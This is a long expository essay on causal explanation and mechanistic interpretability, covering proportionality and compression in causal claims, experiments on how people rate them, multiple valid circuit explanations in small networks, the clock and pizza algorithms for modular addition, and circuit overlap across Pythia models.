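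This is especially awkward for Woodward because he treats the way people reason about causes as evidence of how they ought to. In *Causation with a Human Face*, the book under discussion, he argues that evolution and learning have made people good at causal reasoning. Kinney and Lombrozo consider four responses: saying that people are wrong to compress, denying that they do, saying that they trade proportionality for simplicity, or changing the proportionality criterion to allow some loss of information. They favor the last.

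Suppose smoking twenty Marlboros a day for ten years carried a slightly higher risk of cancer than smoking twenty cigarettes a day of another brand. Someone who wants to avoid cancer would still choose not to smoke at all, so knowing about the brands would not change what they do.

### What a detail is worth

Kinney (2018), in *On the Explanatory Depth and Pragmatic Value of Coarse-Grained, Probabilistic, Causal Explanations*, turned this idea into a measure of how deep an explanation is for a particular person facing a particular decision. It depends on how much the person would pay to learn the state of the cause before acting. Someone who would pay as much to learn whether a patient smokes as to learn the brand too has no use for the brand, although it affects the risk. The price comes from a standard formula in decision theory:

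value of knowing C = average payoff of the best action when C is known − payoff of the best action when it is not

The loss from using a coarser description is the value of knowing the fine variable minus the value of knowing the coarse one. *Building compressed causal models of the world* (Kinney and Lombrozo, 2024) illustrates this with a pharmacy. Type-1 Reptol relieves headaches in 98% of patients, and type-2 Reptol in 70%. Both types of another drug, Psylo, help only 1%. The manager wants to stock every medicine that helps at least a certain share of patients. If the four medicines are equally common, and a right decision scores 1 and a wrong one 0, the average scores are as follows.

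| Share of patients a medicine must help | Knowing nothing | Knowing the drug | Knowing drug and type | Value of the type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 80% | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.25 |

Leaving out the type loses 0.06 bits of information about whether a patient's headache improves, whichever threshold is used. That information is of no use at the 50% threshold, but at 80%, knowing the drug helps only if the type is also known.

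Kinney and Lombrozo prove that for an agent who cares only about predicting the effect accurately, under a logarithmic scoring rule, the value of the lost information equals the number of bits lost. Ranking descriptions by mutual causal information therefore suits this purpose in particular. In *Causal Feature Learning for Utility-Maximizing Agents*, Kinney and Watson (2020) criticize an existing algorithm for ignoring the user's purposes when it groups the states of a cause. They argue that it sometimes groups them too finely or too coarsely for the user.

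Still, the finer variable is never worth less than the coarser one, because anyone who knows the finer variable can ignore the detail that doesn't matter. Like (P\*), Kinney's argument permits a coarse explanation but doesn't make it better, though it permits one in more cases. The coarse explanation is better only if the extra detail takes effort or resources to find, remember or use.

### Woodward's reply

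Woodward wrote in the book that proportionality is pragmatic in the sense that people want to control things and informative causal claims help them do so. But he denied that it depends on "the idiosyncrasies of particular people's interests". Kinney and Lombrozo doubt that he can separate the general interest in control from these particular interests, since the claim about smoking is valuable only because people care about preventing cancer, and some people might not.

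In a comment under the post, Woodward agrees that people often accept some loss but says he meant proportionality as an ideal for cases where other things are equal. In his example of the gas, physics shows that the molecular details hardly matter, regardless of what anyone wants. In the pigeon's case, mentioning red takes no more effort than mentioning scarlet.

Woodward then separates two reasons for accepting a real loss. The first is that a claim like "Smoking causes lung cancer" applies to more situations than a claim about one man smoking Marlboros, which is an advantage for causal reasoning in general. The second is limits on memory, time and communication. He doubts that a single correct standard governs either trade-off. He also asks how researchers could test a theory in which each person makes the trade-off at a different rate, since saying only that people maximize some utility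 function explains little.

Much of this dispute is about which effect is being explained. Whether a medicine helps at least half of patients and whether it helps at least 80% are different effects. Once the manager has chosen one, knowing the drug is either enough to determine the answer or not, regardless of who is asking. Woodward already makes proportionality relative to the effect, so he can accept both results. He cannot account for the effort that detail requires in the same way, because the effort of remembering a drug's type is a fact about the pharmacist, not the medicine.

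### Experiments on compression

Kinney and Lombrozo recruited more than 2,300 adults in the United States online for six experiments. In the first, 450 participants read about research on a fictional insect, mushroom or rock. In the insect version, 1% of larvae developed blue wings in cold tanks, whether humid or dry, and 70% did in warm, dry tanks. In warm, humid tanks, the figure was 70%, 85% or 98%, depending on the participant's group. Participants then rated, from −3 to 3, how good it would be to include various claims in a summary, such as that a warm tank causes blue wings or that a warm, humid tank does.

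In the second experiment, the figure for warm, dry tanks was lowered to 55%, and the 483 participants rated the coarse claim before they saw the detailed ones.

| Blue wings in warm, humid tanks | Blue wings in warm, dry tanks | Bits lost by omitting humidity | Participants who rated "warm" above "warm, humid" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 70% | 0 | 36% |
| 85% | 70% | 0.01 | 21% |
| 98% | 70% | 0.06 | 10% |
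| 55% | 55% | 0 | 39% |
| 85% | 55% | 0.04 | 10% |
| 98% | 55% | 0.11 | 2% |

On average, participants rated the coarse claim slightly higher than the detailed one when it lost nothing, about the same when it lost 0.01 bits, and lower when it lost 0.04 bits or more. The preference for compression was modest, since most participants did not rate the coarse claim higher even when humidity made no difference. But the coarse claim's average rating stayed positive at every level of loss, so people found it acceptable even when they preferred the detailed one.

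In *Evaluations of Causal Claims Reflect a Trade-Off Between Informativeness and Compression*, an earlier report on these two experiments, Kinney and Lombrozo conceded that participants might simply be favoring the stronger cause. A third experiment, with 458 people, tested this using two data sets. The coarse claim's advantage in causal strength over the detailed claim was the same in both. Participants preferred the coarse claim when it lost no information and the detailed claim when the coarse one lost 0.06 bits, so strength alone could not explain the ratings.

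The fourth experiment used the pharmacy. When the threshold was 50%, the 372 participants gave similar ratings to the detailed claim, which specified the type of Reptol, and the coarse claim, which didn't. When it was 80%, they preferred the detailed claim. The researchers excluded another 408 people for failing comprehension checks, but found a similar overall pattern with everyone included. The threshold mostly changed the ratings of the coarse claim and hardly affected those of the detailed one, so participants did not treat useless detail as a fault. In a fifth experiment, 400 people wrote their own summaries, and they distinguished the types more often when the decision required it.

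In the last experiment, 202 players of a game chose between two note cards about healing plants. One had only the fact that mushrooms are stronger than flowers, and the other had a ranking of all five plants. When both cards cost 100 gold coins, a large majority chose the ranking. When the ranking cost 120, many more chose the short card, especially if the mushrooms were nearly equal in strength. Another version of the experiment reproduced the effect of price but not the effect of the plants' strengths. This fits the point about value, that people are more willing to give up some detail when they have to pay extra for it.

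### Experiments on stability

Kinney and Lombrozo treat proportionality and stability as one property. A causal claim is proportional if merging states of the cause loses few bits of information, and stable if leaving out a background condition loses few bits. Their participants mostly responded similarly to both kinds of omission, although failing to find a difference is weak evidence that none exists.

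Vasilyeva, Blanchard and Lombrozo (2018), in *Stable Causal Relationships Are Better Causal Relationships*, had studied stability separately. They asked 182 participants to imagine investigating, for example, whether eating a plant called the yona gives lizard-like creatures sore antennas. Overall, eating yonas raised the rate of soreness by about 40 percentage points. In the stable version, the increase was similar whether the creatures drank salty or fresh water. In the unstable version, it was about 83 points with salty water and 1 point with fresh.

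Participants agreed much less with the claim that yonas cause sore antennas when the relationship was unstable, although the average effect was the same. But the unstable relationship also held for only half the population, which might have lowered agreement. So a second experiment, with 393 participants, varied the share of the population in which the cause worked from 30% to 70%. People still agreed less when the relationship was unstable, and the size of this difference did not depend reliably on the share.

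In the third experiment, 201 participants read about a medical trial in which people who took folate, a B vitamin, ended up with twice the average bone density of people who took a placebo. Some participants read that folate worked equally well for everyone (the stable case), and others read that it worked only for carriers of one of two equally common gene variants (the unstable case). Participants in the unstable case agreed less that folate increases bone density and were less willing to take it themselves, although they did not know their own variant and so could expect the same average benefit. Stability had no reliable effect on their interest in a free brochure or in joining a clinical trial.

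Vasilyeva and colleagues suggest that people see stable relationships as better guides to action. The experiment does not show that this view is correct, because stability did not increase expected bone density. A cautious person could reasonably prefer a sure benefit to a gamble, but participants may also have applied a habit that is useful in other situations.

### From preference to correctness

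In all these studies the researchers supplied the facts, and the claims that mattered for the comparison were true by Woodward's minimal standard. The results show which true claims people prefer, and a study that measured a payoff could also show which claims serve people best. But nobody had to choose between conflicting accounts of how something works, so we can't use the results to judge which of two rival explanations of a network is correct. Even if a hundred engineers find a circuit diagram illuminating, that is little evidence that the network uses the circuit.

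The preferences may not carry over to interpretability either. Kinney and Lombrozo caution that their scenarios take only minutes to understand and that scientists may make the trade-off differently. They also limit their conclusions to explanations of general patterns. They cite a 2017 study by Bechlivanidis and colleagues in which people explaining single events preferred concrete detail even when it did not help predict the effect. Someone asking why GPT-2 wrote "Mary" in one sentence may therefore want more detail than someone asking how it usually picks the right name.

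The choice of grain can also reveal a speaker's priorities. In *Tell me your (cognitive) budget, and I'll tell you what you value*, Kinney and Lombrozo compare the claim that people buy more bicycles in neighborhoods with many children to the claim that they do so in *affluent* neighborhoods with many children. Adding "affluent" may suggest that affluence matters to the speaker's own decisions.

### Is there one true decomposition?

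*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) rejects the idea that each network has one correct division into parts, which interpretability researchers sometimes imply when they talk of carving networks at their joints. A biologist can treat a neuron's firing as a single step in a larger mechanism, or explain it by the opening and closing of ion channels. Neither level is more real, and which one matters depends on the researcher's goal. In interpretability, that goal might be controlling a model's outputs, understanding how it generalizes or detecting deception. This view, called **explanatory pluralism**, holds that science often needs several models that do not reduce to one another.

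The example from biology supports pluralism about levels, because the two accounts of the neuron are compatible, but it doesn't support accepting incompatible accounts of the same level. Williams and colleagues go further and propose judging decompositions by how well they support causal understanding, prediction and intervention, rather than by how well they mirror the network's "real" structure. The coordinate that changes the tens digit in Llama's additions works well for intervention, yet ablating it hardly affects the model's arithmetic. Someone who only wants to change answers can use it, but anyone trying to understand how Llama adds has good reason to reject it, because the model's real causal structure seems to be different.

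### Virtues as signs of truth

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, give truth a larger role. They distinguish explanatory values, the properties researchers actually prefer, from explanatory virtues, the properties that make an explanation more likely to be true. The experiments on human judgment measured explanatory values in this sense. They also argue, in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), that networks contain implicit explanations that researchers can extract, so there is a fact about how well an explanation fits a model.

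Their explanatory virtues framework draws on four traditions in the philosophy of science. It includes accuracy on the data already collected, precision (how much the explanation would rule out if it were true), unification of separate observations, and appeal to general laws. To decide between explanations, they give most weight to simplicity, success on new data, and being hard to vary, which they define with a score:

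score(E) = log P(data | E) − complexity(E)

An explanation is hard to vary if no small edit would raise its score. If fit and length are both measured in bits, adding a detail raises the score when it improves the fit by more bits than it takes to state. For example, if mentioning humidity improves predictions by 0.01 bits per larva and takes 20 bits to state, it raises the score once the data cover more than 2,000 larvae, regardless of anyone's interests.

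The score specifies how much better an explanation must fit to justify more detail, which the experiments on human judgment did not. But the result depends on the amount of data, and a researcher can generate as much data from GPT-2 as computing time allows. With enough data, almost any real difference would justify adding detail, so the score gives little reason to stop at a coarse explanation. It also compares an explanation only with similar ones, so two very different explanations can both be hard to vary.

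Simplicity is also hard to define. Ayonrinde and Jaburi list three measures: the number of entities, the length of the description, and the length of the shortest program that could produce it. These measures can rank the same explanations differently. For example, one sparse autoencoder's account of a network's activity can use fewer dictionary entries than another's and still have a longer description, because identifying each entry takes about 10 bits in a dictionary of a thousand and about 20 bits in a dictionary of a million.

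More fundamentally, evidence that two explanations are true cannot establish which is better. The three-step algorithm for GPT-2 contains fewer claims than a description of the full circuit, so it could be wrong in fewer ways, but that does not make it the better explanation.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi apply the framework to existing methods. They credit circuit analysis with testable causal claims but fault it for studying circuits one at a time, without general laws about which circuits to expect. They see most promise in compact proofs, which use an explanation of a model to prove a lower bound on its accuracy. A better explanation gives a higher bound with a shorter proof. Checking every input gives the best bound but requires the most computation, so researchers still have to balance the two. Nobody yet knows how to get informative bounds for much larger models.

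### Once the goal is fixed

Pluralism settles some disputes about which explanation is better by making the answer depend on the goal. For example, the simpler of Wang and colleagues' two circuits is better for matching the model's usual preference for "Mary", while the larger one is better for predicting what happens when whole classes of heads stop working. People can disagree about which goal matters, but once they choose one, they can rank the circuits by measurement.

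This works only if the goal is specific. People can't use "understanding the model" to rank explanations until they specify what they want to predict or change. Researchers may also not know what they will need. Kinney and Lombrozo speculate that people value information with no present use partly because their goals might change. Similarly, an auditor who does not yet know which failure to look for has reason to keep detail that might become useful later.

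Two explanations can also tie after the goal is fixed. If they agree about every case that matters to an engineer, the engineer can use either. A tie is more serious when the goal is to find out which mechanism a network uses. Ayonrinde and Jaburi begin with such a case, in which two research teams studied the same algorithmic task and proposed different mechanisms for what appeared to be the same model. The mechanisms were inconsistent, so they could not both be correct, whatever the purpose of the explanation.

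## Small networks whose explanations can be enumerated

When two inconsistent explanations of a large network pass the same tests, it is hard to find out how many others would pass too. In a network with only a few neurons, a computer can list every candidate explanation of a given kind and test each one. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) did this to find out whether the usual interpretability tests ever rule out all but one explanation.

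They counted two explanations as incompatible only if both address the same behavior and simplify it in the same way, but propose different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different neurons. This definition excludes pairs that don't conflict, such as a circuit and a coarser algorithm that are both true of GPT-2 small.

### Counting explanations of a tiny network

The main example is a network that computes "exclusive or" (XOR), which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. It has two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. An explanation breaks XOR down into simpler logic gates and specifies which neurons compute them. For example, one neuron might compute whether at least one input is 1, and another whether the inputs are not both 1.

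Méloux and colleagues distinguish two strategies for finding such explanations. In the first, "where then what", researchers look for a circuit that performs the task on its own, then work out what its neurons compute. Méloux and colleagues ran every possible circuit as a separate network and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. To interpret a circuit, they set a threshold for each neuron's activity, counted activity above it as 1 and below it as 0, and looked for a logic gate that would produce those values from the previous layer's values. The circuits had 45,543 interpretations that passed this test, an average of about 536 each.

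The "what then where" approach is to start with an algorithm, look for neurons that carry its variables, and check the match with interchange interventions. The researchers tried only two algorithms on the same network and found 159 ways to place them in it with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, including at least one for each algorithm.

The researchers then repeated the searches on many networks. As the number of neurons per hidden layer rose from two to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. These medians exclude networks where the search found nothing, but they are also undercounts, because the researchers skipped the larger circuits to save time. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one placement of an algorithm.

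Training networks of a fixed size to compute more gates at once had the opposite effect. The number of explanations per gate fell as the number of gates rose from one to four, and did not change significantly after that.

Changes to training helped less. Training to a very low error slightly reduced the number of algorithms that fit. Adding noise to the inputs cut the average number of perfect circuits from 52 to 29 but raised the average number of interpretations per circuit from about 2,300 to 16,400. Even untrained networks that happened to compute a gate had several explanations, so the problem does not come from training alone.

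### What counts as a different explanation

The totals are less alarming because some of the explanations differ very little. Méloux and colleagues list all 24 interpretations of one circuit in another XOR network. These use only six ways of dividing the neurons' activity into 0 and 1. Each division appears in four interpretations, which differ only in the gates they name. For example, a neuron computes OR in one interpretation and copies its first input in another. The two gates give different outputs only when the first input is 0 and the second is 1, a combination that never arises in this circuit.

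The second strategy found 12 placements in the same network, using four of the 56 formulas tested. But the four formulas form two pairs, and the formulas in each pair differ only in whether they describe a neuron as registering "at least one input is on" or the opposite of "neither input is on". Counting each pair as one formula leaves two formulas, one of which is the other with a redundant step added. Ignoring these differences leaves two placements, which locate "at least one input is on" in different neurons. The explanation is still not unique, though the network may have two neurons that carry the same information.

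### Testing two rivals against the criteria

Some of the 24 interpretations assign different roles to the same neurons. According to explanation A, neuron n₁ in the first hidden layer registers "not both inputs are on" and neuron n₂ in the same layer registers "neither input is on". Explanation B swaps these roles. In both, the network outputs 1 when "not both" is true and "neither" is false.

Both can fit because each neuron has three levels of activity, as the published boundaries imply:

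| Inputs that are on | Activity of n₁ | Activity of n₂ |
|---|---|---|
| None | Above 0.321 | Above 0.693 |
| One | Between −0.003 and 0.321 | Between 0.230 and 0.693 |
| Both | Below −0.003 | Below 0.230 |

A gate has only two values, so each explanation has to merge the middle level with one of the others. For n₁, explanation A merges it with the top level and explanation B with the bottom one. For n₂, they do the reverse.

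The information measures don't distinguish A from B. If the four inputs are equally common, the two neurons' values carry 1 bit about the output under either explanation, plus half a bit that is irrelevant to the output and only distinguishes no inputs on from both on. Specificity, in the sense of fine-grained influence, is therefore 1 and proportionality is 0.67 for both explanations. Each neuron alone carries 0.311 bits about the output in either case. Simplicity doesn't distinguish the explanations either, because A and B use the same formula.

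Conditional irrelevance does separate A and B. Suppose an experimenter runs the network with both inputs off, which gives an output of 0, and then lowers n₁ to its middle level. According to A, n₁ still registers "not both", so the output should stay at 0. According to B, n₁ no longer registers "neither", so the output should change to 1. At least one explanation must be wrong about what the output depends on, and Woodward's (P\*) would count against it. The search for interpretations did not include this test, because it used only activity that the four inputs produce.

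Testing noisy inputs could also separate A and B by their stability. Noise might push n₁ across the boundary at 0.321 without changing the output, which would be a problem for B but not for A.

Both explanations may also be wrong. The output may depend on the combined activity of n₁ and n₂ in a way that no pair of gates captures. A finer description, in which each neuron represents how many inputs are on, would then be better than either, and A and B would conflict because each reduces three levels to two values.

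Méloux and colleagues considered preferring the explanation with the fewest parts, but in their experiments this criterion did not narrow the list to one. They also doubt that one extra neuron is reason enough to reject an explanation in favor of an entirely different one. Someone who only wants to predict the output on the four possible inputs can use any explanation on the list.

### The clock and the pizza

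Networks trained on modular addition have too many explanations to list, but researchers can test them on every possible input. Modular addition is arithmetic that wraps around, as on a clock, where 3 hours after 10 is 1. Neel Nanda and colleagues found that a small transformer solved the task by adding angles. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) later argued in *The Clock and the Pizza* that similar networks could learn a different algorithm.

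Both algorithms begin by placing the numbers around a circle. With 12 numbers, each step is 30°, so 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. The **clock** algorithm adds the angles to get 390°, which is the same direction as 30°, the position of 1.

The **pizza** algorithm averages the two points instead:

10 → (0.5, −0.866)  
3 → (0, 1)  
midpoint → (0.25, 0.067)

The midpoint is inside the circle, in the direction of 15°. Every pair that adds up to 1 has its midpoint on the same line through the center, so the line identifies the answer. To turn it into a position on the circle, the network has to double the angle. Zhong and colleagues show that absolute values are enough to do this approximately:

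|0.25| − |0.067| = 0.183  
(|0.25 + 0.067| − |0.25 − 0.067|) / √2 = 0.095

The point (0.183, 0.095) lies at about 27°, and the nearest number is 1, at 30°. The clock algorithm has to multiply the coordinates of the two numbers, which attention can do. The pizza algorithm needs only absolute values, which MLP neurons can easily produce. The trained networks used a more complicated version of this approximation.

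The algorithms give each candidate answer c a different score. If θ is the angle between neighboring numbers, the scores are

clock: cos(θ(a + b − c))  
pizza: |cos(θ(a − b)/2)| × cos(θ(a + b − c))

Both scores are highest at the right answer, but the pizza score is also multiplied by a factor that depends on how far apart a and b are. This factor is 0.97 for 0 + 1 and 0.26 for 10 + 3. It is zero for 1 + 7, because the two numbers are on opposite sides of the circle and their midpoint is at the center. The midpoint for 2 + 8 is also at the center, so it can't distinguish these two sums, even though their answers differ. A network can compensate by using several circles with the numbers in different orders.

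Zhong and colleagues worked with 59 numbers and compared a network with ordinary attention to one with constant attention weights. In the constant-attention network, the score of the right answer depended strongly on the difference between the two numbers. On a scale from 0 (the difference accounts for all the variation) to 1 (it accounts for none), the value was 0.17 for this network and 0.85 for the ordinary one. When they isolated single circles in the constant-attention network, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in its scores and the clock formula about 75%.

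Varying the strength of attention moved networks from one algorithm to the other, with some apparently in between. But only about a third of the one-layer transformers in these experiments arranged the numbers in clean circles, so the two algorithms do not cover everything the networks learned.

### One algorithm behind both

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja et al., 2025) argues that the clock and the pizza are two versions of a single algorithm. The paper compares this algorithm to the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number by its remainders. For example, a number below 91 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 could be 3, 10, 17 and so on. Of these, only 10 leaves a remainder of 10 when divided by 13.

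In these networks, a neuron's activity typically rises and falls like a wave as the input numbers increase. If there are 66 numbers and the wave repeats 11 times, numbers six apart fall at the same point in the wave, so the neuron's activity depends on the remainder after division by 6. If there are 67 numbers, no two fall at exactly the same point because 67 is prime, but some fall at similar points. McCracken and colleagues call a group of these similar numbers an approximate coset, and their algorithm narrows down the answer by combining several groups.

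A network can make the right answer stand out by adding up a few waves. For example, with 12 numbers, a wave that goes around once gives the right answer a score of 1 and its neighbors 0.87, a lead of only 0.13. A second wave that repeats five times gives the right answer another 1 and its neighbors −0.87. The right answer now totals 2, and no other answer totals more than 1. McCracken and colleagues prove that the number of randomly chosen waves needed for a comfortable lead grows only with the logarithm of how many numbers there are.

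Several results suggest that this is a real discovery. The number of waves did grow roughly logarithmically in the trained networks. MLPs with up to four layers kept perfect accuracy when every neuron was replaced with a fitted wave or a sum of waves. Transformers with several layers also needed a more complicated kind of wave in their later layers. With 66 numbers, networks tended to learn waves that correspond to exact remainders. The account is not trivial, unlike the matches with unrestricted maps that Geiger and colleagues discuss, because a network whose neurons did not follow waves would have counted against it.

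The comparison with the remainder theorem has less support. McCracken and colleagues first expected networks to use exact remainders. They found that networks often learned only one wave that matched an exact remainder, alongside several that did not, and then broadened the idea to approximate cosets. As they note in their proof, any neuron that follows a wave satisfies the new definition. Their result about how far the right answer leads the others also concerns a sum of waves and does not depend on remainders.

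*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes similar neurons in two-layer networks as taking a majority vote. Each neuron gives a noisy signal about the answer, and the errors cancel because the neurons' waves are evenly shifted relative to one another. A vote seems closer than the remainder theorem to what the output layer does, since that layer adds up scores. Losing a group of neurons may only reduce the top answer's lead, whereas losing a remainder in the theorem leaves several possible answers. McCracken and colleagues discovered that very different networks add numbers by combining a few waves, but calling this an approximate remainder theorem is closer to a loose redescription.

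### When the difference still matters

To explain why a network answers 1 rather than 2 to 10 + 3, it is enough to say that the waves add up to a peak at 1. The clock and pizza algorithms would both produce that peak, so the difference between them is conditionally irrelevant.

The distinction between the clock and the pizza matters for explaining why a network is more confident about 0 + 1 than about 10 + 3, when the answer to both is 1. The pizza's extra factor explains this, while the clock predicts equal confidence. The factor also helps explain the effect of removing parts of a network. When Zhong and colleagues left only one circle in the network with constant attention, its accuracy fell to zero for particular differences between the two numbers. The ordinary network's accuracy did not depend on the difference.

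A later study, *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025), disputes that the clock exists in trained networks at all. It examined groups of first-layer neurons that follow waves of the same frequency. In a clock, the inputs to such a group should form a ring, because pairs with the same sum would land on the same point of the circle. Instead they formed a filled disc, as in a pizza, even in a network that Zhong and colleagues had released as an example of the clock. The same pattern appeared across hundreds of newly trained networks. The exception was a type of network that receives the two numbers side by side rather than adding them first. Its activity formed a torus, the shape of a ring doughnut.

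However, the two kinds of attention did not produce identical networks. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues recalculated the 2023 measures and found that the ranges overlapped, so neither measure could always identify the kind of network, but the average differences were statistically significant. Some neurons in the networks with ordinary attention also responded directly to the sum of the two numbers, as a clock would require. The original contrast between two algorithms seems overstated, but it partly reflected a real difference of degree.

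Researchers still use the 2023 measures. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) reports scores between 0.976 and 0.990 on the scale on which the pizza network scored 0.17 and the clock network 0.85. These scores rule out the pizza network's dependence on the difference between the numbers, but they do not show that the network is a clock, because networks that receive the numbers side by side also score high.

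### Comparing networks without interpreting them

Both sides of this dispute had to describe an algorithm before they could ask whether two networks shared it. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* proposes a way to skip that step, based on the principle that two interpretations are equivalent if every network that carries out one also carries out the other. Nobody can check every such network, so the method uses a sample:

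1. Make variants of each network by changing components outside its circuit for the task. These changes should leave the interpretation the same.
2. Measure how well a linear transformation can turn the internal activity of one network into that of its own variant, and how well it can turn it into that of the other network.
3. Repeat this many times for both networks, and count how often a network's own variant is the closer match.

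If the variant is closer about half the time, the two networks are as similar as variants of one network, and their "congruity" is near 1. If the variant is always closer, congruity is 0.

The researchers first tested the method on networks whose algorithms they knew. The task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contained each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six solutions, four that sort the list and two that rely on counting, and generated 100 networks for each. Congruity was high between networks with the same solution. Average congruity was 0.43 within the group of sorting solutions and 0.01 between the sorting and counting groups.

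They then applied the method to indirect object identification. Earlier studies had found that GPT-2 small and medium use one circuit for this task and that the Pythia models use another. Congruity averaged 0.73 within one family and 0.92 within the other, but only 0.13 between the families. There were unexplained exceptions, such as a raised score between Pythia-160M and GPT-2 medium. If the method is reliable, researchers could interpret a small Pythia model and apply the interpretation to one with 2.8 billion parameters.

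A third experiment compared next-token prediction with part-of-speech tagging in GPT-2. Congruity averaged 0.48 over all tokens. It was clearly higher for sentence-ending punctuation and for closing brackets and quotation marks, which depend mostly on grammar, but no higher than average for articles and prepositions.

The method doesn't require an explicit algorithm, but it still needs a circuit, because the researchers have to know which components they can safely change. They used circuits that others had found for indirect object identification, and found one themselves for the part-of-speech task. If a network has many equally good circuits, as the XOR networks did, the variants and perhaps the score will depend on which one they choose.

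It also does not determine which grain of explanation to use. Two solutions that sort a list in opposite directions count as the same if "sort, then check" is a detailed enough description, and as different if the direction matters. The intermediate score of 0.43 is consistent with either view. The researchers acknowledge that equivalence depends on a chosen level of abstraction and argue that defining it without one leads to absurd results.

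### From small networks to large ones

One small network with several perfect explanations is enough to show that passing the usual tests does not guarantee a unique explanation. But we cannot infer from it how often this happens in language models. In experiments by Méloux and colleagues, the number of explanations rose with network size and fell with the number of tasks, at least up to four tasks. A language model is much larger and also does far more, so these trends would push the number of explanations in opposite directions.

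They also tried one larger network, which told handwritten zeros from ones and had two layers of 128 neurons followed by three layers of three. They could search only the three small layers, where they found 3,209 valid circuits. If the earlier layers contain any valid circuit, it can be combined with each of these, so the whole network has either no valid circuit or at least 3,209.

Small tasks also make it easy to agree on what a complete explanation would cover. XOR has four possible inputs, and adding two numbers from a set of 59 has 3,481, so researchers can test an explanation on all of them. They can't do this for English sentences, and two explanations that agree on every sentence tested may disagree on others.

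More recent studies have looked for the same problem in language models. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that it persists in Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tests every subset of a chosen group of neurons, rather than every circuit in the model, and finds that alternatives are more common when the model's answer is less certain.

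## Circuit experiments in language models

A language model has too many parts to list every circuit in it. GPT-2 small has about 32,000 connections between its components, and any subset of them is a candidate circuit. Researchers instead use a program to search for one circuit that performs well. To find out whether another circuit would have performed just as well, they have to repeat the search under different conditions. Several groups did this on a large scale in 2026.

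### Backups and self-repair

The first evidence that language models have backup components came from ablation experiments. In 2022, Wang and colleagues found that when the name mover heads in GPT-2 small are disabled, backup heads take over copying names. A year later, in *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath and colleagues described a similar response in a much larger model. When they removed a layer that mattered for recalling a fact, later layers changed their output and compensated for much of the loss. The model's developers had not used dropout, a training technique that switches parts off at random, so training had not directly rewarded the model for coping with missing parts.

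Tigges and colleagues (2024) tracked changes that arose during ordinary training, using copies of Pythia models saved over the course of 300 billion tokens of text. The components that carried out indirect object identification changed, but the algorithm did not. An explanation that named the algorithm was therefore more stable than one that named the attention heads.

Neither result shows that an intact model contains several complete circuits for one task at once. A backup may do little until an experimenter removes the part it replaces, and a model may use only one set of heads at each stage of training.

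### Many circuits for one copying task

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou et al., June 2026) tests whether a model handles rare and common words differently when a program finds a different circuit for each. In its pure copying task, the model reads a random sequence such as A B C D, then some unrelated tokens, then A B C again, and should continue with D. The rule is the same however rare the tokens are.

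Their search program, ACDC, goes through a model's connections one at a time and replaces the signal on each with the signal from a corrupted prompt, in which random tokens take the place of the second A B C. If the model's output probabilities change by less than a chosen threshold, ACDC permanently deletes the connection. The remaining connections are the circuit. The researchers ran ACDC on five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. For each model, they used three separate samples of tokens from each of four frequency bands and three from a mixture of all four, which gave 75 circuits in total.

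The overlap between two circuits was measured as the number of connections in both divided by the number in at least one. Each circuit was also tested on prompts from its own band and from the other bands, with corrupted signals on every connection outside the circuit.

| Model | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Accuracy on own band | Accuracy on other bands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
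| Pythia-70m | 79.5% | 76.3% | 42% | 39% |
| Pythia-160m | 58.9% | 55.7% | 92% | 90% |
| Pythia-410m | 44.6% | 43.0% | 96% | 95% |
| Pythia-1b | 47.8% | 46.5% | 93% | 90% |
| Pythia-1.4b | 38.5% | 36.6% | 88% | 86% |

In the largest model, even two circuits for the same band shared less than 40% of their connections. Yet a circuit that ACDC found for one band worked almost as well on the others. The choice of connections still mattered, since every circuit outperformed 100 random sets of the same size.

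The averages obscure an exception in the largest model, where circuits for the two more common bands correctly copied only 71.7% of tokens from the two rarer bands, about 11 points fewer than the rarer bands' own circuits. The researchers attribute this to size, because circuits for rare tokens were larger. They also repeated the main tests on a second task, matching a verb to its subject. Circuits again worked across bands, but in four of the five models the circuits for common words now had the advantage. The exception therefore doesn't seem to reflect a special mechanism for rare words, though it does mean the circuits are only roughly interchangeable.

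To make sure their procedure could detect a real difference, the researchers trained small transformers to follow one of two rules, depending on the first token of the prompt. Under one rule the model had to copy from the prompt, and under the other it had to ignore the prompt and answer from a memorized table. Ablation confirmed that in six of these models copying depended on attention heads and the memorized answers depended on MLPs. The procedure then found circuits that overlapped by 79% within a rule but only 21% across rules, and the connections specific to one rule did not help with the other.

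Two other results are weaker than they first appear. The researchers took the connections that appear in all five conditions, added those unique to one band, and found that accuracy on the other bands rose by 81% to 97% as much as on that band. But in every model the reported rise equals the entire gap in accuracy between the shared connections and the full circuit. Either the unique connections can replace all the connections that only some conditions share, or the test added more than the unique connections. The researchers also transplanted activity at the final token between prompts from different bands. In the four larger models, the output followed the transplant at least 94% of the time, whether or not the bands matched. But this figure is for the most effective layer, which was late in each network, and the activity there may already contain the answer. The result therefore shows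 that the models represent the answer the same way for rare and common tokens, but it is weaker evidence of how they find it.

How good a circuit looked also depended on the grain at which researchers scored it. Many studies keep or remove whole components, as Wang and colleagues did with attention heads. Keeping a component retains all its outgoing connections, even if the search selected only one. When Bayat Makou and colleagues kept only the shared connections in Pythia-1.4b, accuracy was about 12%. Keeping all the outgoing connections of the same components raised it by 85 percentage points. A list of components can therefore look like a complete explanation even when the selected connections are far from sufficient.

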